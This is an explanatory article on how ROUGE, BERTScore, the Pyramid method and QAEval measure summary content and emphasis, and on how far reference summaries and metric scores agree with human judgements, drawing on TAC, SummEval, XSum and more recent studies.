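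Summary B of the clinic survey, "A few patients complained about long waits at the new clinic", has ten ROUGE-1 matches with the reference. Six of them, in "a few", "complained" and "about long waits", match words in the reference's complaint and reflect shared information. The other four, in "patients" and "the new clinic", don't reflect shared information because they match words in the reference's praise, which B leaves out. Without those four matches, B's F1 would fall from 0.83 to 0.50.

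Doing this for thousands of real summaries requires someone to decide which phrases have the same content. Deutsch and Roth got those decisions from an existing collection of human annotations.

### The Pyramid Method

The annotations follow the Pyramid Method, which Nenkova and Passonneau introduced in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (2004). People write different but equally good summaries of the same source, so an annotator reads several reference summaries and marks the phrases that express the same fact, whatever their wording. Each such fact is a summary content unit, and its weight is the number of references that contain it. A candidate's score is the total weight of its units divided by the highest total it could have reached.

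*Overview of the TAC 2008 Update Summarization Task* (Dang and Owczarzak, 2008) gives an example from the Text Analysis Conference (TAC), the successor to the conference for which Lin designed ROUGE. Four references describe the rescue of a Russian mini-submarine. All four report that it was trapped underwater, three that cables had snagged it, and one that this happened in eastern Russia, so these units of information have weights of 4, 3 and 1. A candidate with one unit of weight 4 and two of weight 1 has a total of 6. The average reference has eight units, and the eight heaviest units total 18, so the candidate scores 6 ÷ 18, or 0.33.

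With these weights, the method comes much closer to measuring emphasis than ROUGE or BERTScore does. Suppose four people summarise the clinic survey. All four report that patients praised the clinic and that most patients were satisfied, and two add that some patients had to wait. The three units then have weights of 4, 4 and 2. The table compares each summary's total with its ROUGE-1 score against the original reference.

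| Summary | Total weight (out of 10) | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| A (balanced, own words) | 10 | 0.16 |
| C (praise only) | 8 | 0.63 |
| "Some patients praised… but others complained…" | 6 | 0.80 |
| B (complaint only) | 2 | 0.83 |

The two columns rank the summaries in opposite orders. But the result depends on the annotator treating "a majority" as a separate unit. An annotator who marked only "patients praised the clinic" would give the third summary full marks. Later researchers have tried to define where one unit ends and the next begins. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) introduced "atomic" units, which need no further splitting, but *QAPyramid* (2024) calls even that definition ambiguous. The weights also require several references, because with only one, every unit weighs 1.

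To test how reliable the scores were, Nenkova and Passonneau annotated the same summaries separately. Their agreement was 0.81 on a scale where values above 0.67 count as good. The chance of misjudging how two summaries compared was 35% with one reference, 14% with four and 10% with five. Nenkova and Passonneau acknowledge that the method ignores the order of the units and the connections between them, and that it takes a lot of work.

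### How much of each score comes from shared content

For TAC 2008, 58 programs wrote 100-word summaries of 48 sets of about ten news articles. Each set had four reference summaries, and annotators had marked the content units in all the summaries. Deutsch and Roth calculated what share of each program's score came from links between phrases marked with the same content unit. The share averaged 25% for ROUGE-1 and 15% for BERTScore. The ROUGE figure is an upper limit, because whenever a word could be linked in more than one way, they chose the link that made the share larger. Shared content accounted for more than half of the ROUGE score in only 4% of the summaries, and for more than half of the BERTScore in none.

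The programs were poor by current standards, which probably lowers these shares. Their average Pyramid score was 0.23, compared with 0.65 for the human writers, so there was little shared content to match. Even so, a measure of shared information should have scored these summaries near zero, but ROUGE and BERTScore gave them credit for other matches.

The annotations are also less complete than the calculation assumes. Deutsch and Roth treat any two phrases without a common unit as having different meanings. But in *Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality*, Deutsch, Bedrax-Weiss and Roth (2020) wrote questions about the noun phrases in 20 of the references and found that 21% of them concerned details that no unit covered. For example, one unit recorded that "several churches have been attacked" but not that the attacks were in Baghdad. A candidate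 that correctly mentioned Baghdad would get no credit for it, so the true shares are probably somewhat higher than 25% and 15%.

### Topic words and complete statements

Deutsch and Roth's second analysis uses grammar instead of human annotations. Software labelled the words in each summary, and a link counted towards a category only if both linked words belonged to that category. The topic categories include nouns, verbs, adjectives, numbers, names and noun phrases. The information categories require a verb to match together with its subject, its object or both. For instance, "Joey walked and Reese ran" and "Joey walked and Reese sprinted" share four words. "Joey" and "walked" count as information because they match as subject and verb, but "Reese" does not because the verbs differ.

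The analysis covered the TAC 2008 summaries and abstractive summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles by two neural systems from 2017 and 2019. The table gives the percentage of each score that came from each kind of match. The categories overlap, so the rows do not add up to 100.

| Metric and collection | Topic | Information | Stopwords |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1, TAC | 70.6 | 2.2 | 54.6 |
| BERTScore, TAC | 57.9 | 0.9 | 32.4 |
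| ROUGE-1, CNN/Daily Mail | 75.0 | 6.7 | 48.4 |
| BERTScore, CNN/Daily Mail | 59.2 | 3.2 | 28.7 |

These figures exaggerate the problem. On the same TAC summaries, information accounts for 25% of ROUGE-1 in the first analysis and 2.2% in the second, largely because the second uses a strict grammatical definition of information. By that definition, "Nadal lost to Federer" shares no information with "Federer beat Nadal yesterday", because the verbs and their subjects differ. The topic category is also so broad that it includes almost every meaningful word. The first analysis is better evidence of the problem's size because it relies on people's judgement of meaning. The second shows that the pattern also holds for newer systems that write their own sentences.

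The earlier preprint of the study also compares the 2017 and 2019 systems. ROUGE-1 rose from 39.2 to 41.9 out of 100, a gain of about 7%. When Deutsch and Roth counted only matching combinations of subject, verb and object, the score rose from 5.8 to 7.1, a gain of 22%. The score for noun phrases rose by about as much as ROUGE-1. A developer who looked only at ROUGE-1 would have seen little of the improvement in the statements themselves.

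### Why agreement with human ratings does not settle the question

Most of the evidence for ROUGE is that its scores agree with people's ratings, so Deutsch and Roth tested how strong that evidence is. They recalculated ROUGE using only matches between noun phrases. In the clinic example, this version could count matches on "the new clinic" and "long waits" but not on whether anybody had praised or complained about anything. They compared the new scores with the TAC assessors' ratings of how well each summary met the reader's request.

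When the average scores of whole programs were compared (the system level), the correlation with human ratings was 0.79 for noun phrases alone and 0.80 for full ROUGE. For individual summaries, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.49. So a score that contains almost no information about who did what can agree with human ratings nearly as well as ROUGE does.

The likely reason is that the TAC programs copied sentences from the articles. A summary with the right names and nouns usually contained the right sentences, with their facts intact, so word matching was a good way to identify the programs that found the relevant material. Dang and Owczarzak report a correlation of 0.946 between ROUGE-2 and the Pyramid score across the programs, which is strong evidence for using ROUGE-2 for that purpose.

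Among the eight people who wrote the references, the same correlation was only 0.276. Eight writers are too few for a firm conclusion, but an earlier test by Nenkova and Passonneau had a similar result. They ranked human summaries of three sets of articles by the words they shared with other human summaries, and the average correlation with the Pyramid ranking was never above 0.35. Word matching seems to be much less informative when all the summaries cover the right material. This is usually the case when comparing a balanced summary with a one-sided one, because both are about the right subject.

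Deutsch and Roth also checked ten other metrics, including ROUGE-2 and several that use embeddings. Nine of them correlated more strongly with ROUGE-1 than with the Pyramid score, by 0.12 to 0.29. The tenth, QAEval, correlated about equally with both (0.59 with ROUGE-1 and 0.57 with the Pyramid score). These correlations are weaker evidence than the analysis of links, because two formulas that compare the same pair of texts will tend to agree whatever they measure. Deutsch and Roth regard the result as suggestive.

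### What a one-sided summary keeps

Like summary B, any summary that leaves out one side of a story still earns points for the names, places and objects that both sides share. In a longer summary, these shared words recur in many sentences, so a writer can replace a favourable statement with an unfavourable one about the same people and recover much of the score lost by the omission, especially on BERTScore, which gives partial credit for near matches.

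Stating the proportions as numbers would not help these metrics much, because matching numbers contributed only 1.5% of ROUGE-1 and 1.7% of BERTScore on the TAC summaries. *FinNuE* (2025), a study of financial text, shows that BERTScore can remain high when a 4% rise in revenue becomes a 40% rise, because the metric treats "4" and "40" as similar symbols.

Better matching of statements would not be enough either, because proportion is often expressed by a modifier. Deutsch and Roth note that their definition of information leaves out the nationality in "the Turkish journalist". It also leaves out the modifier "most" in "most patients". "Most patients praised the new clinic" and "Some patients praised the new clinic" have the same subject, verb and object, so a metric that compared only those three parts would treat them as identical.

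### Later evidence

Kaster, Zhao and Eger (2021) reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Global Explainability of BERT-Based Evaluation Metrics by Disentangling along Linguistic Factors*. They used a regression to estimate how much BERTScore depends on shared words and on similar grammar, word forms and meaning, using people's ratings to measure similarity of meaning. The coefficients for shared words and meaning were 0.61 and 0.27 on machine translations, and 0.67 and 0.12 on a collection of English sentence pairs.

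Kaster and colleagues then compared how the metrics scored a true paraphrase that shared few words with the original and a scrambled sentence that shared many. In one case, the original was "Shark injures 13-year-old on lobster dive in California", and the scrambled version ended "on dive lobster in California". Across 1,452 such cases, the metrics clearly favoured the scrambled sentences. On a smaller set of 100 more natural examples, they slightly favoured the paraphrases. The tests used single sentences, so the results do not show how BERTScore scores the choice of content in a longer text.

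*BackTrend* (2026) compares language models' predictions of emerging research topics, written as short phrases, with a reference list. It reports two cases in which BERTScore ranked a wrong prediction above a correct one because the wrong one shared technical vocabulary with the reference.

Deutsch and colleagues designed QAEval, the most direct attempt to fix the problem while keeping the reference. It generates a question for each noun phrase in the reference and looks for the answer in the candidate. On average, 42% of its score came from shared content units, compared with 25% for ROUGE. The 2020 version made many mistakes, particularly in deciding whether a candidate contained an answer. Current language models would probably make fewer.

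For the clinic reference, one question might be "Who praised the new clinic?", with the answer "Most patients". Summary B doesn't answer that question, so it would score zero. The summary that begins "Some patients praised the new clinic" would get half marks. QAEval grades an answer by the words it shares with the reference answer, and "some patients" shares one of two.

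## Does the reference carry the right emphasis?

QAEval can include a question about who praised the clinic only because the reference mentions the praise. If the reference were instead summary B, "A few patients complained about long waits at the new clinic", QAEval would include no question about the praise. ROUGE-1 would give summary B a perfect 1, and the balanced sentence used as the reference so far would score 0.83.

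All reference-based metrics rest on the assumption that a candidate is better the closer it is to the reference. The assumption is fairly safe for subject matter, since any competent summary of the survey will mention patients and the clinic. It is much weaker for emphasis, because one person chose what the reference includes, what comes first and how strongly each point is worded, and the metric scores candidates as if those choices were correct.

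### Where references come from

Many summarization datasets use references that were written for another purpose. Narayan, Cohen and Lapata built XSum, one of the most widely used, from 226,711 BBC articles published between 2010 and 2017 (*Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, 2018). The reference is the article's introductory sentence, usually by the journalist who wrote the story, and a program has to produce a similar sentence from the rest of the text. The articles average 431 words and the references 23, so the journalist had to leave out nearly everything.

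In one of their examples, the reference says that a man and a child died when a light aircraft made an emergency landing on a beach in Portugal. Almost anyone would lead with that. But a summary of a story about a disputed policy may have room for the government's claim or the opposition's, but not both. A program that chose a different claim from the journalist's would lose points.

### How much human summaries differ

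If a text had one correct emphasis and one natural way to express it, people summarising it would produce similar summaries. *References Matter* (Casola, Liu and colleagues, 2025, also released as *Evaluation Should Not Ignore Variation*) measured how similar such summaries are, using three collections in which several people had summarised each source. The study scored each human summary against the others of the same source, as if a program had written it.

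| Collection | Sources | Human summaries per source | Average length in tokens | Average ROUGE-L between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 100 news articles | 11 | 43 | 28.5 |
| GUMSum | 48 documents in 12 genres | 5 | 52 | 27.5 |
| DUC 2004 | 489 news articles | usually 4 | 12 | 24.9 |

The scores are out of 100. By ROUGE's own logic, the people who set the standard do badly against it.

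Experts don't agree much more closely. Lyu and Ke (2025), in *Not too long do read*, collected short descriptions of scientific papers from the annotated bibliographies of review articles, where researchers explain in a sentence or so why a paper matters. When several researchers had described the same paper, their descriptions averaged 21.6 on ROUGE-L and 0.882 on BERTScore. The best of five language models on those metrics, Google's Gemma 3, scored 20.2 and 0.882 against the researchers' descriptions. The researchers' lead on BERTScore appears only in the fourth decimal place.

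Low scores between people's summaries don't prove that they emphasise different things, since two writers can make the same point in different words, as summary A does. But some of the difference is in content, because Pyramid scores ignore wording and were still unreliable with a single reference.

The choice of writer also affects individual scores. For a typical SummEval article, the highest and lowest ROUGE-1 scores among the human summaries were about 35 points apart. The scores of the machine summaries of an article spanned less than 20 points on average, and those of recent language models spanned much less. Casola and colleagues caution that the two ranges are not strictly comparable, because the human and machine summaries were scored against different sets of references.

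SummEval can also be used to check inherited references. One of its 11 human summaries is the set of highlights that the news site published with the article, and crowd workers wrote the other ten specifically as summaries. When Casola's group scored the highlights against those ten, the word-matching metrics ranked them below every machine, with one exception, while BERTScore put them close to the language models. The highlights are the official reference for this collection, so for years developers tuned their programs towards a text that would itself have ranked near the bottom on the word-matching metrics. Earlier critics had found that such highlights contain extraneous facts and pointers to other articles.

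### What happens to rankings when the reference changes

Developers mostly use ROUGE and BERTScore to rank systems, so a noisy reference would matter little if the ranking stayed the same. Casola and colleagues picked one human summary at random for each source, ranked the systems against those references, and repeated this 100 times. They compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated rankings and −1 for reversed rankings.

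| Systems ranked | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, 16 older systems and 4 language models | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| SummEval, 16 older systems | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| SummEval, 4 language models | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| GUMSum, 4 language models | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| DUC 2004, 4 language models | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.71 |

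A correlation of 0.63 means that two rankings put about 18% of the pairs of systems in opposite orders. With 20 systems, about 35 of the 190 pairs change order when different people write the references. With BERTScore's correlation of 0.79, about 20 do. The evidence for BERTScore's greater stability comes from this one collection. On GUMSum, BERTScore's rankings of the four language models were almost unrelated to one another, and on DUC 2004 ROUGE was more stable.

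The reason is probably the size of the gaps between the systems' scores. With all the references in use, the four models' BERTScores on GUMSum ran from 90.2 to 90.4 out of 100, and a new reference can easily reverse differences that small. On DUC 2004, their ROUGE-1 scores ran from 37 to 48, so noise is less likely to change their order. Casola and colleagues suspect that the very short summaries there, at most 75 characters, also helped keep the ranking stable. Four systems form only six pairs, so the figures in the last three rows are rough.

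Stability across references can be a weakness in a metric meant to measure emphasis. If a one-sided reference replaced a balanced one, such a metric should rank the summaries differently. BERTScore gives partial credit for almost any word on the same subject, so some of its stability may come from being insensitive to what the reference stressed.

### Ratings of summaries by language models

Casola and colleagues also collected new human ratings, because most earlier ones covered systems from before 2020. Three master's students in computational linguistics rated nine summaries of each GUMSum document, five by people and four by language models, without knowing which were which. They scored coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance from 1 to 5.

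The models did about as well as the people who wrote the reference summaries. On relevance, the closest of the four criteria to a judgement of emphasis, Claude 3.5 averaged 4.26, Qwen 2.5 4.23, the human writers 4.22, Llama 3 4.09 and GPT-4o 4.07. Raters chose a Claude summary as the best of the nine 17% of the time, compared with 9% for the average human writer.

Casola and colleagues then checked whether the metrics gave higher scores to the individual summaries that the students preferred, and described the correlations as weak to non-existent and lower than for the older systems in SummEval. Adding references improved the correlations on SummEval but left them unchanged or slightly lower on GUMSum. The ratings were bunched near the top of the scale, so there was little variation for any metric to predict. Casola and colleagues add that the four standard criteria miss some aspects of quality,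 such as whether a summary of an opinion piece preserves its stance.

### Framing in the references

Pastorino and Moosavi provide the most direct evidence about the emphasis of the references. They estimated how many of 15,499 machine summaries of XSum articles, from 27 systems, were framed, meaning that they presented the story through a recognisable interpretation. They also estimated the rate for the BBC's own reference sentences.

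Three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-nano, labelled each summary as framed or not framed by majority vote. To check these labels, a linguistics expert labelled 320 randomly chosen machine summaries and settled doubtful cases with a second expert. Cohen's kappa between the models' majority labels and the experts' labels was 0.616, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts agreed with 77.8% of the models' "framed" labels and disagreed with 16.3% of their "not framed" labels.

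Pastorino and Moosavi used these two percentages to correct the totals, counting each "framed" label as 0.778 of a framed summary and each "not framed" label as 0.163. If the jury labeled 60 out of 100 summaries as framed, the corrected rate would be (60 × 0.778) + (40 × 0.163), or about 53%, which is the rate they report for the BBC's sentences on political news. For health and science they report 31%, which corresponds to about 24 "framed" labels in 100.

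The correction always returns a rate between 16.3% and 77.8%, so it pulls all the estimates towards the middle. It also assumes that the jury's labels are equally reliable for every kind of summary, but the two percentages come from machine summaries on all topics and would be different if framing were more or less common. Where framing is rare, a larger share of the jury's "framed" labels will be false alarms. The 31% for health and science may therefore be too high, and the 53% for politics too low. Even so, a substantial share of the references probably contain some framing.

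ROUGE-1 measures agreement with the journalist, whether or not the journalist was neutral. In the South African meat story, the BBC's plain sentence has 19 words and the machine's sentence about a "growing scandal" has 18. They share five words ("South", "Africa", "been", "meat" and "a"), so the machine's sentence scores 0.27. Because F1 is the same in both directions, the plain sentence would also have scored 0.27 if the journalist had written the scandal sentence and the machine the plain one. Any program that also wrote about a growing scandal would then have scored much higher.

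A framed reference can still carry the right emphasis. If a BBC article is itself about a scandal, a summary that uses the word "scandal" keeps the article's emphasis. The "framed" label means only that a summary interprets the story, so the 53% is not the share of references that misrepresent their articles.

Some of the findings favour the references. Nearly all the more capable models, such as GPT-4 and Claude, exceeded the human rate of framing on political news, and many exceeded it on health and science. Systems trained on XSum, whose reference summaries are BBC sentences, framed less often than the same models without that training, by about 8 to 19 percentage points. Imitating these references seems to have made the systems more restrained, although Pastorino and Moosavi note that a low rate can also reflect poor writing. Most of the systems are now old, and newer ones may behave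 differently.

### References that leave most of the source out

A reference can also give the wrong weight to a source by covering too little of it. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, listed the key facts in 1,800 conversations and found that the existing human references contained 39.1% of them on average, compared with 81.7% for summaries by GPT-5. The human references contained 81.8% of the key facts for doctors' consultations, 17.7% for media interviews and 15.1% for meetings. Fewer than half the sentences in the meeting references contained any key fact.

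Zhou and colleagues conclude that ROUGE and BERTScore may penalise a summary for including more of the key facts and reward one that resembles an incomplete reference. If a council spends most of a meeting on housing and a few minutes on parking, but the reference mentions only parking, a summary that covers both in proportion will lose precision for every word about housing.

Length explains much of the shortfall. The interview references are about two sentences long, too short to cover the 15 key facts in the average interview. A brief reference can still be well proportioned if it picks the most important points. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, largely produced the lists of facts. Human annotators reviewed only the facts that the model had first proposed and then rejected, so the study may favour summaries that emphasise what a model would.

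Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, using five other collections that included news, science and European law. Annotators ranked the human reference against summaries by five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without knowing which was which. They preferred the reference in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model and collection. The reference scored higher for informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT and Claude scored higher for coherence. When the researchers commissioned new human summaries, the human advantage in informativeness and faithfulness grew on every collection.

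The two studies are compatible if the quality of a reference depends mostly on how it was produced. Doctors' notes follow a professional format and cover most of what matters, whereas a two-sentence description of a broadcast was probably never meant to replace it. Liu and colleagues also found that human writers compress more than models do and follow the order of the source less closely. Human-written references therefore reflect more decisions about emphasis, and a model that makes different but equally sound decisions will score lower.

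*Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems* (2024) tested the effect of poor references by replacing a growing number of them, each with three random sentences from the source. ROUGE-1's agreement with people's ratings of relevance was sensitive to this change, and combining ROUGE-1 with a metric that ignores the reference made it more robust. But random sentences are an easy kind of error to study because they have no consistent slant. If every reference had the same slant, the scores would favour programs that shared it.

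### What more references can and cannot repair

Extra references help most with wording. Tang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Metrics Are Guilty*, had a language model rewrite each reference in ten ways and kept the candidate's best score. A second model classified 94.6% of the rewrites as preserving the meaning, and the metrics matched people's ratings more closely. Rewrites help in the same way that a second clinic reference helped summary A, but they don't require a second writer.

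But the rewrites keep the emphasis of the original. If summary B were the only reference, all ten rewrites would be about the waits, and one-sided candidates would have more references to match. One of the ten instructions is to "alter the tone", so a candidate with the wrong tone might even match one of the rewrites.

References written by different people select different content, so using several makes rankings more stable. On SummEval, when only the best-matching reference counted, ROUGE needed five to ten references to become as stable as BERTScore was with one. Averaging scores across references worked better, and with more than three, average ROUGE-L was more stable than BERTScore. Casola and colleagues recommend averaging instead of taking the best match.

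Averaging is also safer for emphasis, because under the best-match rule a slanted candidate can score well by matching a single slanted reference. If five journalists each wrote a reference for a political story, and each independently had a 53% chance of framing it, the chance that at least one reference was framed would be 98%. With averaging, the other references would pull down the score of a candidate that shared one journalist's slant. The 98% only illustrates how the rule works, since real journalists are not independent and framed references might lean in different directions.

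Whether extra references are worth collecting depends on the purpose. *Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric*, the study that introduced QAEval, compared one reference with four on the TAC 2008 news summaries. With one reference, agreement with people on the average scores of whole programs was largely the same, but agreement on individual summaries was less stable. One reference may therefore be enough to separate good programs from bad ones, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether a particular summary is lopsided.

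Adding references won't correct a habit that all the writers share. If every journalist leads with conflict, all ten references will too, and their average will make that look like a consensus. Clear instructions might help more. Casola and colleagues found that people's summaries resembled one another most in GUMSum, and they attribute this to its stricter guidelines. Guidelines could ask writers to give each viewpoint the weight it has in the source, which would bring references closer to the standard of proportion. The formula would still have to penalize candidates that departed from those references, and in the clinic example changing "most" to "some" lowered a summary's score very little.

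## How closely do the scores agree with human judges?

A metric can be useful even with imperfect references, as long as its scores usually match human ratings. Published figures for ROUGE and BERTScore range from perfect agreement to none, depending largely on which summaries the researchers compared and what they asked the raters to judge.

### Averages and individual summaries

In a typical study, several systems summarise the same sources, and every summary gets a metric score and a human rating. Researchers can then measure agreement at two levels.

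Researchers calculate the system-level correlation by averaging each system's metric scores and human ratings over all the sources, then correlating the two lists of averages. This shows whether the metric can identify the better system. They calculate the summary-level correlation by correlating the scores and ratings of all the summaries of one source, repeating this for every source, and averaging the results. This shows whether the metric can identify the better of two summaries of the same text.

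At either level, they can choose between three coefficients, all of which run from −1 to 1:

- Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the points on a chart of scores against ratings follow a straight line. For each item, one takes the score's distance from the average score and the rating's distance from the average rating, and multiplies the two. The coefficient is the sum of these products divided by √(sum of squared score distances × sum of squared rating distances). It depends on the size of the gaps, so a few very good or very bad summaries can dominate it.
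- Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's calculated on ranks. It reaches 1 whenever a higher rating always goes with a higher score, even if the points follow a curve.
- Kendall's coefficient counts pairs. If the metric and the raters put *P* pairs in the same order and *Q* pairs in opposite orders, and there are no ties, it is (*P* − *Q*) ÷ (*P* + *Q*). A value of 0.5 means that they agree on three pairs out of four.

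The choice of correlation coefficient often matters less than the level at which the correlation is computed. *HaRiM+* (2022), which proposes another summary metric, reports that different coefficients showed the same trends in its tests.

The two levels can give opposite impressions of the same data. Suppose three programs wrote the clinic summaries A, B and C, and each also summarised a second survey. A reader rates program A's summaries 5 out of 5 on both surveys, program B's 1 and program C's 3. The ROUGE-1 scores for the clinic are the ones calculated earlier, and those for the second survey are invented.

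| Program | ROUGE-1, clinic | ROUGE-1, second survey | Average ROUGE-1 | Reader's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.16 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 5 |
| B | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 1 |
| C | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 3 |

On the clinic survey, ROUGE-1 puts all three pairs in the wrong order, so Kendall's coefficient is −1. On the second survey it puts all three in the right order, so the coefficient is 1. The summary-level correlation is the average of the two, 0. But the average scores across the two surveys rank the programs A, C, B, as the reader does, so the system-level correlation is 1 by Kendall's or Spearman's method and 0.97 by Pearson's.

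Real studies use far more sources, and their system-level correlations are usually higher than their summary-level ones. A high system-level correlation helps a developer choose between programs, but it is much weaker evidence that the metric would detect that a particular summary is misleading.

### Ratings of news summaries, 2004 to 2020

Lin tested ROUGE in 2004 against human judgements of news summaries from the Document Understanding Conference. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) reports Lin's conclusion that extra references improved the agreement but a single reference was enough. The systems of that period were weaker and scored lower than later ones, so agreement on their summaries does not guarantee agreement on better ones.

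In *Neural Text Summarization* (2019), Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues repeated the test under newer conditions, using 13 systems' summaries of 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles. Five people rated each summary for relevance (whether it selects the important content), consistency (whether its facts match the article), fluency (the quality of each sentence) and coherence (how well the sentences work together).

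Pearson's coefficient between ROUGE-1 and relevance ratings was 0.07 with one reference, 0.03 with five, and 0.05 with ten. When the researchers compared rankings of the systems instead, Kendall's coefficient was 0.29 with one reference and 0.28 with five or ten. This means that ROUGE-1 ranked about 64% of pairs in the same order as the raters, compared with 50% expected by chance. The results for the other three qualities were similar, and extra references did not improve agreement on any of them.

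The scores correlate poorly with human ratings partly because people disagree about what is important. In a separate experiment, Kryściński and colleagues asked people to summarise 100 news articles and highlight the sentences they had relied on. Of the 16.6 sentences in an average article, 5.4 were highlighted by at least one person, 0.6 by at least three, and 0.03 by all five. Asking people to answer three set questions about the article raised the number highlighted by at least three to 1.4. No metric could closely match relevance ratings from people who differ this much.

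*SummEval* therefore put more work into the ratings. Five crowd workers and three experts who had written about summarisation rated 16 systems' summaries of 100 articles from the same collection, scoring the same four qualities from 1 to 5. This gave 12,800 ratings. The experts then discussed the cases where they differed most, and their agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect.

The crowd workers' average ratings barely correlated with the experts'. One summary of a story about a Buckingham Palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover was factually correct but contained the phrase "caught on camera camera camera". The experts gave it 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency, while the crowd workers gave it 3.2 and 2.8. The crowd workers seem to have formed one general impression of a summary and used it to rate all four qualities. The 2019 study aimed to capture the judgement of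 an average English speaker, so its very low correlations may partly reflect noisy ratings.

Fabbri and colleagues compared the metrics with the experts alone, at the system level, and scored every summary against 11 references. These are the values of Kendall's coefficient:

| Metric | Relevance | Consistency | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
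| ROUGE-L | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| BERTScore | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

On relevance, ROUGE-1 and BERTScore each agreed with the experts on about 71% of pairs of systems, which is useful but far from reliable. Relevance was also one of the two qualities on which the experts disagreed most with one another.

ROUGE's higher figures for consistency are surprising, because it cannot check facts. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that most of the systems copied heavily from the articles, and a copied sentence is seldom false. Their data fit this explanation, since a measure of copied passage length that ignores the reference had a correlation of 0.65 with consistency, higher than ROUGE-1 or ROUGE-2. The link between copying and accuracy would not hold for a system that rephrases more.

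BERTScore's correlation with human judgments of consistency depends almost entirely on which variant is used. The correlation was 0.04 for F1, 0.66 for recall and −0.19 for precision. A developer who reported only recall could present BERTScore as a fairly good guide to accuracy.

### Systems with similar scores

Most of these correlations include pairs of systems that differ widely in quality, which are easy to rank correctly. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, point out that researchers rarely compare systems so far apart. In the recent papers they surveyed, the average reported improvement on CNN/Daily Mail was half a point of ROUGE-1 on a 100-point scale.

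They therefore recalculated Kendall's coefficient using only pairs of systems with close metric scores. They used *SummEval*'s relevance ratings and a second collection, REALSumm, in which annotators had checked whether summaries by 25 systems contained facts from the reference.

| Pairs of systems compared | ROUGE-1, *SummEval* | ROUGE-1, REALSumm |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Pairs within 0.5 points of each other | 0.08 | 0.00 |

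For the gaps that researchers usually report, ROUGE-1 was therefore little or no better than chance. BERTScore also did worse on close pairs, but its performance dropped less. On *SummEval*, its correlation fell from 0.77 for all pairs to 0.42 for the closest fifth.

The estimates for close pairs are rough because the closest fifth of the pairs in *SummEval* contains only about 24 pairs, and the human rankings are unstable. When the researchers drew two random samples of 100 articles, the human rankings from the two samples had a correlation of at most about 0.85. Even with all pairs included, the 95% confidence interval for ROUGE-2 on *SummEval* ran from −0.09 to 0.84, which is consistent with anything from no agreement to very strong agreement.

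This uncertainty may also help explain why BERTScore's correlation with relevance is 0.77 in this study and 0.43 in the previous one, although both used the same ratings. The studies also computed the scores differently. Deutsch and colleagues averaged each system's scores over all 11,490 articles in the test collection, which made the metrics' own rankings nearly constant. Fabbri and colleagues scored the 100 rated articles against 11 references each.

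*Revisiting the Gold Standard* found the same pattern in a larger set of ratings. Annotators checked which facts from the reference appeared in 12 systems' summaries of 500 news articles. The researchers sorted the 66 pairs of systems into six equal groups, from the closest in human score to the furthest apart. In the closest group, ROUGE-1 ordered six of the 11 pairs correctly and BERTScore five. In the furthest group, both ordered all 11 correctly.

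ROUGE can still track progress over a long period. Deutsch and colleagues note that any single gain in score may not reflect a real improvement, but systems that keep scoring higher will probably get better on average. Comparing current language models is harder because their scores are often very close, as the BERTScores on GUMSum were.

### Good and bad summaries in one sample

Including summaries of very different quality can also inflate a correlation over individual summaries. For *SQuALITY*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2022) hired writers to read science fiction stories of 3,000 to 6,000 words and write summaries that answered questions about them. For 100 questions, three raters then scored one human summary and two machine summaries from 1 to 100, without knowing which summary a person had written.

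Both machine summaries came from BART, a language model that could read only about a fifth of an average story. One version read the opening, and the other read the sentences that a search program ranked as most relevant to the question. The table shows the average ratings for overall quality and the average metric scores on the full test set.

| Writer | Human rating | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
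| BART, opening of the story | 18.1 | 40.2 | 85.3 |
| BART, relevant sentences | 27.9 | 41.5 | 85.5 |
| Human | 91.3 | 46.6 | 86.2 |

The metrics put the three in the right order, but the human writers' lead of 63 points over the better machine shrinks to 5 points on ROUGE-1 and 0.7 on BERTScore. Wang and colleagues then calculated Pearson's coefficient between the scores and the ratings of individual summaries:

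| Summaries included | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| All 300 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| 200 machine summaries | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| 100 human summaries | 0.07 | 0.01 |

On a chart, the 300 summaries would form two clusters, one with low ratings and slightly lower scores and the other with high ratings and slightly higher scores. The correlation of 0.63 comes from the difference between the clusters. Within each cluster, scores don't rise with ratings, so the scores can't be used to tell which of two machine summaries, or two human ones, is better. Using fewer references made no substantial difference.

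The comparison within each group is more relevant today because the gap in quality between machine and human summaries has narrowed so much. The weak correlations that Casola and colleagues found for recent models fit the same pattern.

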